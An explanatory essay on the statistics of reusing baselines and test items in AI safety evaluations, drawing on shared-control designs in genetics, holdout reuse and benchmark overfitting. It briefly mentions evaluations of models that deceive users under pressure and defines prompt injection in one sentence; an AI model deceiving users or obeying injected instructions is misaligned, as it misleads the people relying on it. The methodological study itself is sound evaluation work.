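# Reusing the same baseline and test items across AI safety evaluations

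## Controls, confirmation tests and benchmarks

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves where misbehaviour could do harm, such as whether it lies under pressure or helps with a dangerous request. Most such tests are comparisons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on the same 904 scenarios and published a leaderboard. Developers also compare each new model with the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported mixed results against Mythos 5 on the company's standard safety evaluations, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compared that model with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Running every model on one fixed test is cheap and keeps the numbers comparable, but it also makes many conclusions depend on the same data. Geneticists have worked out what happens when a finding and its confirmation rely on one control group, and computer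 scientists what happens to a test set when its results steer later development.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 1,000 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive its user. The old model misbehaved on 200 of them, and the developer kept its answers. The new model misbehaves on 160. To confirm the improvement, the developer runs the new model through the same scenarios again, counts 163 failures, and compares that with the same 200. Both comparisons favour the new model, but the second adds little independent evidence of improvement because it reuses the scenarios and the old model's answers.

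The rerun added some evidence, though less than it seems. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary from run to run. Rerunning the new model makes it less likely that its 160 was luck, but doesn't check the old model's 200. If the old model had an unusually bad run, that skews both comparisons. The old model's answers are a *baseline sample*, meaning the measurements that a developer compares other results against. A baseline sample used in more than one comparison is a *shared control*.

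The scenarios raise a similar worry. Each one is an *item*, and the 1,000 items represent a much larger *item population*, which is all the situations of this kind that the developer might have written down. These 1,000 may include an unusual number that the old model handles badly, and rerunning the new model on them would never reveal this.

Developers do not always store the old model's answers. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. It included the same note with its GPT-5 results. Collecting new answers from the old model addresses the first worry but not the second.

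### The null hypothesis and the 1.96 threshold

The *null hypothesis* is that there is no difference, which here means that the two models misbehave at the same underlying rate. A *type-1 error* is declaring a difference when there is none. The type-1 error rate is the share of true null hypotheses for which a test makes this error.

A test needs some way of saying how surprising a result would be if the null hypothesis were true. The usual one is the *z-score*, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, and the standard error is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. In the example the old model failed on 20% of items and the new one on 16%. With 1,000 answers on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, so z = 4 / 1.7, or about 2.3. (This arithmetic treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, which is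 a simplification, because both models faced the same items.)

When the null hypothesis is true and the samples are large, z-scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, and only 2.5% of them exceed 1.96. This cutoff is the one-sided 2.5% threshold, called "one-sided" because only a difference in the hoped-for direction counts. The developer's z-score of 2.3 exceeds it. If the new model had failed on 170 items instead of 160, z would have been about 1.7, and the developer could not have declared an improvement. Researchers often report the same information as a *p-value*, the probability of a z-score at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. For a z-score of 2.3, the p-value is about 1%.

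The 2.5% is the share of comparisons with no real difference that pass the test, and the share of passes that are mistaken can be far larger. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 comparisons, and only 100 involve a real difference. If the test detects 80 of those, it will also pass about 22 of the other 900, so more than a fifth of the declared differences are errors. Anyone who makes many comparisons and expects few real differences therefore has good reason to want a second test.

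### Why a second test persuades

The standard requirement for a new drug in the United States is two separate trials that each pass the one-sided 2.5% threshold, as Zhan, Kunz and Stallard (2022) explain in *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?*. If the drug does nothing and the trials are independent, both pass with probability 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or one time in 1,600. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* applies the same rule to pairs of studies, one in animals and one in people, and notes that large reproducibility projects often use it too.

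A single trial that had to reach a z-score of about 3.23 would give the same protection against chance as two trials, letting a useless drug through one time in 1,600. Zhan and colleagues found that when both trials draw on identical populations, pooling the patients into one such test works better than running two separate tests. It guards against type-1 errors at least as well and detects more drugs that work. The case for two trials is stronger when they differ in their patients or clinics, because a fault peculiar to one trial would not be expected to affect the other. When the populations differ, the pooled test also loses its clear advantage, because it does not always protect against type-1 errors.

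Regulators want each study to be "convincing on its own". *Combined P‐Value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of the two RESPIRE trials, which had p-values of 0.004 and 0.144. A pooled analysis ruled out "no effect", yet the drug failed the two-trial rule because the second trial did not pass by itself.

All of this rests on independence. The general formula for the chance that a true null passes both tests is

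P(both pass) = P(first passes) × P(second passes, given that the first did).

If the two models are equally bad, the chance of passing the second comparison after passing the first is 2.5% when the tests are independent. It would be 100% if the second test repeated the first on identical data, and the confirmation would be worthless. The developer's second comparison lies somewhere between, because it reruns the new model but reuses the old model's stored run. For example, if each model has an 18% chance of failing any item, the old model's stored run could still come out at 20% by bad luck, which would happen about one time in twenty. The new model's rerun will come out at around 18%, but compared with the stored 20% it has about a 13% chance of passing the 1.96 threshold. Passing the first comparison is also a sign that the baseline may have been unlucky, since an unlucky baseline makes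 passing easier. The average rise in the error rate depends on the sample sizes, and geneticists have calculated it.

Two tests may not be independent even when they share no measurements. *Windfalls and pitfalls*, a review of population genetics, points out that two groups of people from one population share recent ancestors, so a misleading link between a gene and a disease in the first group is somewhat more likely to recur in the second. It adds that the size of this effect in actual studies is unknown and may be small. Successive versions of an AI model often share training data and methods, much as the two groups share ancestors, but evidence about AI is needed to tell whether this has a similar effect.

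### Case-control studies, holdouts and benchmarks

A *case-control study* compares people who have a disease (the cases) with people who do not (the controls). In a genome-wide study, researchers read hundreds of thousands or millions of points at which people's DNA commonly differs, and test whether one variant at each point is more common among the cases. So many tests can produce many false positives, or type-1 errors. At the 2.5% threshold, a scan of 500,000 variants with no link to the disease would produce about 12,500. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* reports that many published associations failed when others tried to repeat them, mostly because the original findings were false positives.

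Geneticists therefore work in two stages, and *Combining controls can improve power in two-stage association studies* (Liley, 2018) describes the usual procedure. In the first stage, *discovery*, they test every variant and keep those with a small p-value, for example below 5 in a million. In the second stage, *confirmation* (geneticists say "replication"), they test only the variants they kept, in new cases and new controls, with a looser threshold such as 5 in 10,000. A variant counts as a finding if it passes both stages, its effect has the same direction in both, and it passes a very strict test on all the data together.

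Confirmation on new people also gives an unbiased estimate of a variant's effect. Variants that pass the discovery stage do so partly because chance exaggerated their effects, a bias known as the winner's curse. Liley notes that if researchers reuse the discovery controls, the estimate stays biased and the results of the two stages are correlated even where there is no true association, so the usual thresholds allow more type-1 errors. Researchers may still want to reuse controls because they can be expensive and hard to recruit. Similarly, some of the developer's four-point improvement may exist only because the old model happened to score low when its answers were stored, and comparing against those same answers again will not correct for that.

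Machine learning has its own version of the confirmation stage. Researchers randomly split their data into a training set, which they use to develop a model, and a *holdout*, which they use only to check results. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that because the model does not depend on the holdout, its score there is a valid estimate of how it would do on new data from the same source. The paper adds that p-values are likewise valid only if the analyst chose the analysis without examining the data, a condition that is often forgotten.

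A *benchmark* is in effect a holdout that a whole field shares. Researchers may train their models however they like, and the models are ranked by their scores on the same items. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that such test sets should have been locked away according to statistical theory, but researchers made them freely available online. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled images, and each may have involved many unreported evaluations.

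These designs are similar, but they can fail for different reasons. In genetics, the problem comes from the shared control and arises even if researchers fix every step of the analysis in advance. With a holdout, the problem comes from *adaptive reuse*, which means testing again on the same data after earlier results have influenced what is tested. This can happen without a control group. A developer faces both problems when they compare successive versions of a model with the same stored answers, on the same items, and adjust the model between comparisons.

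### Why scores fall on new items

The obvious way to check a suspicious result is to write new items. If the new model does worse on these than on the old ones, the original result may have been false, but there are several other possible explanations. Telling them apart matters because they call for different remedies.

*Adaptive overfitting* occurs when the score on reused items exceeds the score on fresh items from the same population because results on the reused items guided development. It can happen without cheating, or even training on the items. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 18%, runs each on the same 1,000 items and keeps the best. That version will typically show a failure rate of just under 16% on those items, but about 18% on 1,000 fresh items from the same population. Choosing the version by its score is enough to create this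 gap, and repeated rounds of adjustment can widen it.

Researchers measure the effect of reusing test items in slightly different ways. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) defines it as the gap between accuracy on the test set and on the underlying population. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the extra test accuracy gained by choosing a model's training settings by test score instead of by score on separate data.

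*Contamination* occurs when benchmark items or their answers appear in a model's training data. The Max Planck essay notes that because today's models train on vast collections of internet text, evaluators often cannot know what a model has seen, and a worse model may simply have "crammed better for the test". Contamination can inflate a score the first time anyone runs the benchmark, before developers have any results to act on. Keeping the items secret helps prevent contamination, but it does not prevent adaptive overfitting if the developer still learns the score after each attempt.

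The last is *distribution shift*, where the new items come from a different population, and may be harder or just different. In that case the old score may have been perfectly sound for the old items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks and copied the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, and they put most of the fall down to slightly harder images. To separate the causes they split the drop into parts. Write S for the old items and S′ for the new ones, D and D′ for the populations behind them, and A for a model's accuracy. Then

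A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The difference between a model's scores on the old and new items has three parts: how much the old items overstate its performance, the effect of distribution shift, and chance in the draw of new items. Chance is the easiest to rule out, because with 10,000 new items it should rarely shift the score by more than one percentage point. The first part does not separate contamination from adaptive overfitting.

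Recht and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single model, there is no clear way to tell how much of a score drop on a new test set comes from adaptive overfitting and how much from harder items. Comparing many models provides more evidence. Harder items should lower the scores even of models that nobody tuned on the benchmark, whereas adaptive overfitting should increase with tuning and so affect later models most.

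Some safety tests are hard to put in one category. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and warned that both tests were splits of data used in training. If the model trained on the test items themselves, the tests are contaminated. If it trained only on other items from the same collection, the scores may be accurate for attacks of that kind but give little evidence of how the model handles new ones, as OpenAI cautions.

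We therefore cannot conclude from a drop in performance on new items that reuse caused it, or from repeated success on old items that a model improved. The genetic result and the theory of adaptive reuse both describe when repetition misleads, but each depends on assumptions about what the tests share and how earlier results influence later choices. Which of those assumptions hold when developers compare AI models on the same items and against the same baseline, and how can developers reuse both without drawing false conclusions?

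## How shared controls inflate false positives in genetics

In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of British research groups, published genome-wide studies of seven common diseases. It compared about 2,000 people with each disease against a single group of 3,000 controls. The project included 17,000 people and cost £9 million, according to the Sanger Institute's *Largest ever study of genetics of common diseases* (2007). Giving each disease its own 3,000 controls would have required 35,000 people.

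Sharing controls does little harm when each disease is considered separately. A variant with no link to either disease has a 2.5% chance of passing the one-sided test for Crohn's disease and the same chance for rheumatoid arthritis, whether or not the two tests share controls. Sharing also barely changes the usual correction for testing several diseases. Zaykin and Kozbur (2010), in *P-value based analysis for shared controls design in genome-wide association studies*, found that researchers who correct for three diseases as though the tests were independent would report a p-value of 0.055 when the correct value is 0.05, a small error on the cautious side.

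Shared controls become a problem when a researcher treats one comparison as support for another. This happens when two related diseases seem to involve the same variant, or when a confirmation study reuses the discovery controls.

### Why an unlucky control group misleads twice

Suppose a variant sits on 20% of chromosomes and has nothing to do with a disease. A researcher tests for it in 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls. Everyone carries two copies of the chromosome, so each group has 2,000 copies to compare, and the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.3 percentage points. To pass the 1.96 threshold, the variant must be about 2.5 points more common among the cases. Null variants that pass by chance have an average gap of about 3 points.

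Because the groups are the same size, about half of that gap typically arises because the cases happen to carry the variant too often, and the other half because the controls carry it too rarely. The controls therefore show roughly 18.5% instead of 20%. If the researcher recruits 1,000 new cases, they will typically show the true 20%, but comparing them with the old controls still gives a gap of 1.5 points, more than half of what is needed to reach the threshold in the confirmation test.

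The same reasoning gives a formula for groups of any size. Let the discovery stage have n0 controls and n1 cases, and let the confirmation stage add n1′ new cases and n0′ new controls, which the researcher pools with the old ones. Write m0, m1, m0′ and m1′ for the variant's observed frequency in each group. The two stages measure

D1 = m1 − m0

D2 = m1′ − (n0 m0 + n0′ m0′) / (n0 + n0′).

If the variant has no effect, all four frequencies have the same expected value, and each has a variance of v divided by the size of its group, where v depends only on how common the variant is. The old controls' frequency, m0, is the only measurement that appears in both differences. It enters D1 with weight −1 and D2 with weight −n0/(n0 + n0′), so the covariance of the two differences is

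[n0 / (n0 + n0′)] × (v / n0) = v / (n0 + n0′).

The variances are v(1/n0 + 1/n1) for D1 and v(1/(n0 + n0′) + 1/n1′) for D2. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives the correlation between the discovery and confirmation z-scores:

ρ = √[ n0 n1 n1′ / ((n0 + n0′)(n0 + n1)(n0 + n0′ + n1′)) ].

The correlation is the same for rare and common variants because v cancels out. It depends only on the ratios between the group sizes, so doubling every group leaves it unchanged.

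With four groups of equal size n, the formula gives √(n³ / (2n × 2n × 3n)) = √(1/12), or about 0.29. If the researcher recruits no new controls, n0′ is zero and the formula gives √(n³ / (n × 2n × 2n)) = 0.5.

Because the two z-scores are correlated, a null variant's discovery z-score helps predict its confirmation z-score. If the discovery z-score is z, the confirmation z-score follows a bell curve centred on ρz, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Null variants that pass discovery at 1.96 have an average z-score of 2.34. With reused controls, a null variant with that average score has a confirmation z-score centred on 1.17 instead of zero, and about an 18% chance of exceeding 1.96 again. Averaging over every discovery z-score above 1.96 gives the figures below.

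| Controls in the confirmation test | Correlation | Share of null variants that pass confirmation after passing discovery | Threshold that restores 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New controls only | 0 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| Old controls plus equally many new ones | 0.29 | about 9% | about 2.56 |
| Old controls only | 0.5 | about 18.5% | about 2.90 |

In a scan of 500,000 variants, about 12,500 null variants would pass discovery by chance. Confirmation with new controls would leave about 310 of them, pooling old and new controls would leave about 1,100, and reusing the old controls alone would leave about 2,300. Confirmation with the old controls alone still removes most of the false positives, but it leaves more than seven times as many as the researcher expects.

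A larger control group reduces the problem because its average is less likely to be far off. If the researcher had 10,000 controls and 1,000 cases at each stage, reusing all the controls would produce a correlation of only 0.09, and about 4% of the null variants that passed discovery would also pass confirmation. As the control group shrinks relative to the case groups, the correlation rises towards 1.

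### How a strong first result makes a weak second one look real

A strict discovery threshold does not solve the problem. Fewer null variants reach the second test, but those that do are more likely to have had unusual controls, and so are more likely to pass again. Zaykin and Kozbur calculated the effect for the Wellcome Trust design, where the correlation between two diseases' test statistics is 0.4, using two-sided p-values, which count differences in either direction. If a null variant has a p-value below 0.01 for one disease, it has a 19% chance of a p-value below 0.05 for a second disease. If its first p-value is below 0.0001, the chance is 37%. With separate controls, the chance would be 5% for either threshold. Simulated data gave almost exactly the same percentages.

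One example from the consortium's own results is a variant at PTPN2, a gene that helps regulate inflammation. The variant had very strong links to Crohn's disease (p = 4.6 × 10⁻⁸) and type 1 diabetes (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶). It also had a p-value of 0.019 for rheumatoid arthritis, which would normally go unnoticed in a scan of half a million variants, but here it seemed to support the idea that the three inflammatory diseases share a cause.

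The Crohn's result corresponds to a z-score of about 5.5. If that was due to chance, then with a correlation of 0.4, the expected z-score for rheumatoid arthritis would be about 2.2 even if the variant had no effect on that disease. The observed z-score was about 2.3. Zaykin and Kozbur's correction raises the p-value for rheumatoid arthritis from 0.019 to 0.39, and also accounting for the diabetes result raises it to 0.71.

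However, independent studies had already confirmed the links to Crohn's disease and diabetes. If those links are real, the large z-scores came mostly from the patients, and there is much less reason to think the controls were unusual. Zaykin and Kozbur used frequencies estimated in the independent studies to calculate a corrected p-value of 0.037. The right correction therefore depends on whether the first finding is true. Someone confirming a finding for a single disease doesn't yet know whether the first finding is true, and has to set the threshold as though it were false.

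Bias remains even when the first finding is real. In a simulation modelled on a genuine association between a genetic variant and Crohn's disease, a second disease with no link to the variant had a p-value below 0.05 about 20% of the time. Researchers had selected the variant because its first result was striking, and such results tend to reflect some luck as well as a true effect.

### Correcting the threshold

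Since the correlation is known in advance, researchers can allow for it. Liley sets out three designs. Method A is the standard procedure, with new controls at the confirmation stage. Method B compares the new cases with the old and new controls together. Method C pools all the controls and uses the whole pool at both stages, which suits a researcher who has one control group and must either split it or use it twice. For method C, the derivation above gives a simpler correlation. With N controls in the pool,

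ρ = √[ n1 n1′ / ((N + n1)(N + n1′)) ].

Zaykin and Kozbur point out that this is the same correlation Dunnett derived in 1955 for experiments that compare several treatments with one control group.

In methods B and C, the researcher keeps the discovery threshold and makes the confirmation threshold stricter, until null variants pass the whole procedure exactly as often as they would under method A. If zα is the discovery threshold and zβ the ordinary confirmation threshold, both as z-scores, the corrected threshold is always higher than

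ρ zα + √(1 − ρ²) zβ,

provided we leave aside the final test on all the data. This expression has an intuitive meaning. It is the right threshold for a null variant that only just passed discovery, since ρzα is where we would expect that variant's second z-score to fall. Variants that passed by a wider margin need a higher threshold. When the discovery threshold is very strict, almost every null variant that passes does so narrowly, and the expression becomes accurate. At looser thresholds it can be too lenient. With a correlation of 0.5 and both thresholds at 1.96, it gives 2.68, which would let through more than 4% of the null variants that had passed discovery. The correct value of 2.90 has to come from numerical calculation.

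Raising the threshold makes real effects harder to confirm, but pooling controls gives the confirmation test a larger control group, which makes it more precise. Whether sharing controls is worthwhile depends on the net effect on *power*, the chance that a study detects a real effect.

Liley's main example is a study of rheumatoid arthritis with 20,169 controls and 5,539 cases at discovery, and 8,806 controls and 6,768 cases at confirmation. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.17. At the usual genome-wide thresholds, the z-score a variant needs at confirmation rises from about 3.5 to about 4.2, again leaving aside the final test on all the data. Pooling the controls also raises the expected z-score of a real effect by about 20%, which nearly offsets the higher threshold. Pooling still increases power overall because the correlation helps real effects too. A real variant that did well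 at discovery keeps some of that advantage in the second test. Liley puts the gain at about 4%, and the researchers would have needed more than 2,000 extra controls to achieve it under method A.

The gain is larger when the discovery stage has many more controls than cases and the confirmation stage has similar numbers of each. With 15,000 discovery controls and 5,000 people in each of the other groups, the gain reaches 8%. Very large or very small effects gain almost nothing, because any method will detect the very large ones and miss the very small ones. Liley concedes that such gains may make little difference to a single study, but they require no extra resources if the old data are already available.

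Researchers can also plan for sharing from the start. In one of Liley's examples, a team can afford to genotype 10,000 more people for its confirmation stage. If it recruits 6,000 cases and 4,000 controls and reuses its old controls, it gets more power than any split of the 10,000 would give without sharing. For rare diseases, researchers can reuse the cases instead, testing them against two separate control groups. This is almost always more powerful than dividing the cases in half. Liley calls it "partial replication" because it checks the controls but cannot reveal whether the original cases were unusual.

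### Exaggerated effects

The corrected threshold controls how often a null variant passes, but it does not correct the winner's curse, which exaggerates the estimated effects of the variants that pass. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* distinguishes two sources of this bias. *Selection bias* comes from applying a strict threshold. *Ranking bias* comes from sorting a million variants and looking at the top of the list, where the variants tend to be those whose estimates were most inflated by chance.

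Effect sizes are exaggerated most in borderline findings. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* measured this for body mass index by randomly dividing data from UK Biobank, a large British research database, into three equal parts 100 times. Some variants crossed the usual genome-wide threshold (p below 5 in 100 million) in only some of the divisions, and when they did, their estimated effects were up to five times their average across all 100. For variants whose smallest p-value was 1 in 10 trillion or lower, the exaggeration was under 25%.

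In the example of the variant carried on 20% of chromosomes, which has no real effect, a confirmation study with new cases and new controls would typically shrink the apparent gap from 3 points to about zero. If the researcher compared the new cases with the old controls alone, the expected gap would be 1.5 points, half the original. Pooling the old controls with equally many new ones would reduce the expected gap to about 0.75 points.

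*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* points out that exaggerated discovery results can make genetic findings replicate less often than expected, and so make the field look unreliable. These failures are a useful warning sign, and reusing the same controls in the replication study hides some of them. The effect shrinks less than it should, so the finding looks more solid than it is.

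Under method B, the researcher can use the pooled controls to decide whether the variant passes, then estimate its effect by comparing only the new cases with the new controls. For variants chosen at discovery, that estimate is free of the original bias, although selecting again based on the confirmation result can introduce more bias. This comparison is impossible without new controls.

### When the control group has a systematic fault

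The old controls may differ from the population for a lasting reason, not only by chance as assumed so far. A laboratory might misread a particular variant in the control samples, or the controls might come from a region where the variant is unusually rare. *Winner's Curse Correction and Variable Thresholding Improve Performance of Polygenic Risk Modeling* notes that the Wellcome Trust consortium genotyped its cases and controls in different batches, so errors that affected one batch more than the other could look like genetic differences. The paper's analysis therefore excluded any variant whose rate of missing readings differed by more than one percentage point between cases and controls.

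Liley calculated the highest type-1 error rate each method allows when one group has a fault of this kind, no matter how large the fault is. The table shows these limits for a discovery threshold of 5 in a million and an ordinary confirmation threshold of 5 in 10,000.

| Group with the fault | Method A: separate controls | Method B: old controls added at confirmation | Method C: all controls used at both stages |
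|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery controls | 5 in 10,000 | no limit | no limit |
| New controls | 5 in a million | 5 in a million | no limit |
| Discovery cases | 5 in 10,000 | below 5 in 10,000 | lower still |
| New cases | 5 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |

Under method A, a bad enough fault in the discovery controls guarantees that a null variant passes the discovery stage. The confirmation test doesn't have that fault, so the variant passes it only by chance. Under methods B and C, both tests use the faulty controls, and the chance that the variant passes both can approach 100%.

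No correction to the threshold can prevent false positives caused by a systematic error in the shared controls. Suppose a laboratory error makes the variant appear on 17% of the controls' chromosomes instead of 20%. With 1,000 people in each group, this 3-point error adds about 2.4 to the z-score at both stages. With 10,000 people in each group, it adds about 7.5, and the variant will almost certainly pass the corrected threshold of 2.90. A larger study reduces chance error but not systematic error, so the systematic error becomes easier to mistake for a discovery. Even if the researcher raised the threshold further, a large enough error or study could still produce a false positive.

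Sharing controls can help with some kinds of fault. If the new controls are unreliable, method B produces fewer false positives than method A, because the old controls dilute the error. In Liley's example, a study of frontotemporal dementia, researchers had checked the discovery controls for neurological disease but knew less about the new ones. If 10% of the new controls had the disease, sharing would raise power by up to 5%. Methods B and C are also less likely to confirm a false positive caused by a fault in the discovery cases, because their confirmation test is stricter. Whether to share therefore depends partly on which group the researcher trusts most.

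The best protection is to compare control groups with each other. The Wellcome Trust consortium drew half of its controls from people born in Britain in 1958 and half from blood donors. It compared the two halves before merging them and found few differences. Liley recommends a similar check on every variant that passes, which is practical because few variants usually pass. The check fails if both control groups have the same fault, for example because one laboratory processed both with a faulty procedure. In that case method A fails too, and only outside data can distinguish the error from a real effect. The check is also impossible under method C with a single uniform control group.

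Liley also suggests a test of whether sharing controls is appropriate. Researchers should be able to swap the two control groups without spoiling the match between cases and controls at either stage. A confirmation study in a completely different population therefore should not reuse the old controls.

### Combining studies that share people

Overlapping samples also cause problems when researchers combine results instead of using one to confirm another. If two equally sized studies have z-scores z1 and z2, the usual combined score is (z1 + z2)/√2. This is correct when the studies are independent, but if the z-scores have a positive correlation ρ, their sum varies more, and the researcher must divide by √(2 + 2ρ) instead. Two z-scores of 2 combine to 2.83 if the studies are independent but only 2.31 if the correlation is 0.5, which raises the one-sided p-value from about 0.002 to about 0.010.

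Zaykin and Kozbur extend this to any number of studies of different sizes. Their method uses only the p-values, the sample sizes and the direction of each effect, and in their tests it performed almost exactly as well as pooling the original data. It works best when a variant affects every disease in the same direction. Some variants raise the risk of one disease and lower the risk of another, so their z-scores cancel when added. Zaykin and Kozbur propose a second method for these variants, which squares the z-scores before adding them so that direction no longer matters. In a simulation with ten diseases, three with reversed effects, the first method detected the variant 26% of the time and the second 98%. When all ten effects were identical, both methods detected it about 92% of the time.

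Ignoring the overlap can produce false discoveries. LeBlanc, Zuber and colleagues (2018), in *A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies*, simulated two studies of 12,500 people each, with 5,000 people in common and no real genetic effects. They then applied a method that uses the results for one trait to decide which results for another to accept. The method produced an average of 245 discoveries among 100,000 variants, all of them false, compared with none when the samples were separate.

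They also varied the number of shared controls in real data on schizophrenia and bipolar disorder while keeping the total number of controls the same. The number of discoveries rose from 255 with no shared controls to 479 with 4,000 and 2,986 with 10,000. Nobody knows which of these associations are real, but larger samples can't explain the increase.

LeBlanc and colleagues remove the excess by transforming each pair of z-scores to eliminate the correlation caused by the overlap. With 10,000 shared controls, this reduced the count to 213. Overlap still reduces the power to detect real effects, because people who appear twice do not provide twice the information. In a simulation with 400 real effects, the corrected analysis detected 243, compared with 283 for equally large studies with no overlap.

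Overlap between studies has become harder to avoid as genetic databases have grown, and published results often do not show how much there is. Nguyen, Büyükgöl and colleagues (2026), in *A resource of "bottom-line" variant associations for 1,281 complex traits*, combined published studies of the same trait in the same ancestry group. They found 270,492 associations when they treated the studies as independent, and more than four-fifths of these had not appeared in any single study. After they estimated the overlap from the studies' results and corrected for it, 45,272 remained.

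To check the uncorrected method, Nguyen and colleagues set aside the largest study of each trait, combined the rest, and found that only 27% of the resulting associations also appeared in the study they had set aside. Even that figure may be too high, because large studies often include people from earlier, smaller ones, so the overlap that the check was meant to expose may also have affected its result. However, some of the associations that failed the check may be real but too weak to reach the strict threshold in the largest study.

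Some overlaps have a smaller effect. *Large-scale cross-cancer fine-mapping of the 5p15.33 region reveals multiple independent signals* found six pairs of studies of different cancers with correlations above 0.05, the highest being 0.08, and all six pairs had shared controls. At the one-sided 2.5% threshold, if one study produced a false positive, a correlation of 0.08 would raise the chance of a false positive in the other from 2.5% to just under 4%.

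Relatives split between two studies can affect results much as shared participants do, though *Windfalls and pitfalls* left open how large the effect is. Tu and Ochoa (2026), in *Genetic association meta-analysis is susceptible to confounding by between-study cryptic relatedness*, measured it by splitting datasets into men and women, analysing each half separately and combining the results as if they were independent. In a study of 914 members of large Mexican American families, the combined test statistics were noticeably too high for 20 of 21 traits. In a study of 11,721 people that did not deliberately recruit relatives, they were noticeably too high for only one of 33 traits. The effect is small in ordinary studies of that size, but it grows with sample size in both Tu and Ochoa's theory and their simulations. In databases with hundreds of thousands of people, even distant relatives could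 matter.

They offer a correction that estimates the correlation from the test statistics, so a researcher does not need to know who is related to whom. In their simulations, it restored accurate error rates but did not recover the statistical power lost because of relatedness.

Many researchers now check their results in a separate database. *Association Between Socioeconomic Status and Atrial Fibrillation* used a large heart rhythm dataset in which up to 395,739 people, or 38% of the total, might also have been in its data on income and deprivation. It therefore repeated the analysis with FinnGen, a Finnish database that shares no participants with UK Biobank. *ReverseGWAS identifies combined phenotypes associated with a genotype in GWA studies* took 582 associations that had passed both discovery and validation within UK Biobank and looked for them in FinnGen. Of the 551 it could test,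 518 replicated. A high success rate was to be expected, because all of them had already passed a very strict threshold. Using FinnGen also guards against faults specific to UK Biobank's participants or measurements, which no correction for correlation could detect.

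## What is shared when AI models are compared

In the genetic studies, researchers reused a group of people. A safety evaluation can reuse the baseline's recorded results, the test items, or the grader that decides whether an answer counts as misbehaviour. To isolate the effect of each kind of reuse, we assume for now that developers never change a model in response to its results. Under this assumption, two comparisons can mislead together only because of what they share.

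### Four parts of a score

Suppose an answer scores 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it does not. The score is the sum of four parts:

score = model's average + item difficulty + model-by-item effect + sampling noise.

The model's average is its failure rate across the whole item population, which is what the developer wants to know. Item difficulty is how much more often models in general fail on this item than on the average item. The model-by-item effect is specific to one model on one item. For example, a model might lie more readily than other models when a scenario involves money, and less readily when it involves a colleague. Sampling noise is chance variation from one run to the next.

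This way of thinking about AI tests is recent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that researchers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen population, and separated variation due to the choice of questions from variation in a model's answers to each question. The formula above also divides the variation between questions into a part that all models share and a part that they do not.

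Here, d is the variance of item difficulty, v is the variance of the model-by-item effect and s is the variance of the sampling noise. If a developer collects R answers to each item and averages them, the noise variance falls to s/R, but d and v stay the same. The examples below use d = 0.05, v = 0.04 and s = 0.12. These add up to 0.21, which is the variance of a single score for a model that fails 30% of the time (0.3 × 0.7).

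### Why sharing items sharpens a comparison

If a developer tests the old model on 1,000 items and the new model on a different 1,000, one set may happen to be harder. The variance of the difference between their failure rates is 2(d + v + s/R)/1,000. If both models face the same items, each item's difficulty raises or lowers both scores equally and disappears when the developer subtracts one from the other, leaving

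2(v + s/R) / 1,000.

With one answer per item, sharing the items reduces the standard error from 2.05 percentage points to 1.79. An improvement of 3.7 points would have a z-score of 1.8 with separate items and 2.1 with shared ones, so it would pass the 1.96 threshold only if the items were shared. With ten answers per item, sharing the items reduces the standard error from 1.43 points to 1.02. This reduction is proportionally larger because there is less sampling noise, which sharing items does not reduce.

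To get this benefit, the developer has to subtract one model's score from the other's on each item, then calculate the standard error from how much those differences vary. Comparing the two overall failure rates as if they came from separate tests loses the benefit. Miller calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra data, and recommends that technical reports include the paired differences and their standard errors.

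Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, an unpaired analysis can detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Paired analysis can still give the wrong standard error if the items are not independent. Safety scenarios are often versions of one template rewritten for several settings, and a model that fails one version will tend to fail the others. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of a question by treating the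 whole question as the unit of analysis, and cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) provides software for paired and clustered comparisons, and notes that all the methods it uses are decades old.

### What a rerun on the same items can check

Testing both models on the same items removes item difficulty from the comparison, but not the model-by-item effect. If the 1,000 items happen to suit the new model, it will look safer than it is, and it probably will again if the developer reruns both models on those items.

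The formula for the correlation between the two comparisons follows from what they share. Each run's difference has a variance of 2(v + s/R)/n, where n is the number of items. The sampling noise is new each time, but the model-by-item effects are not, so the covariance of the two differences is 2v/n. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

ρ = v / (v + s/R).

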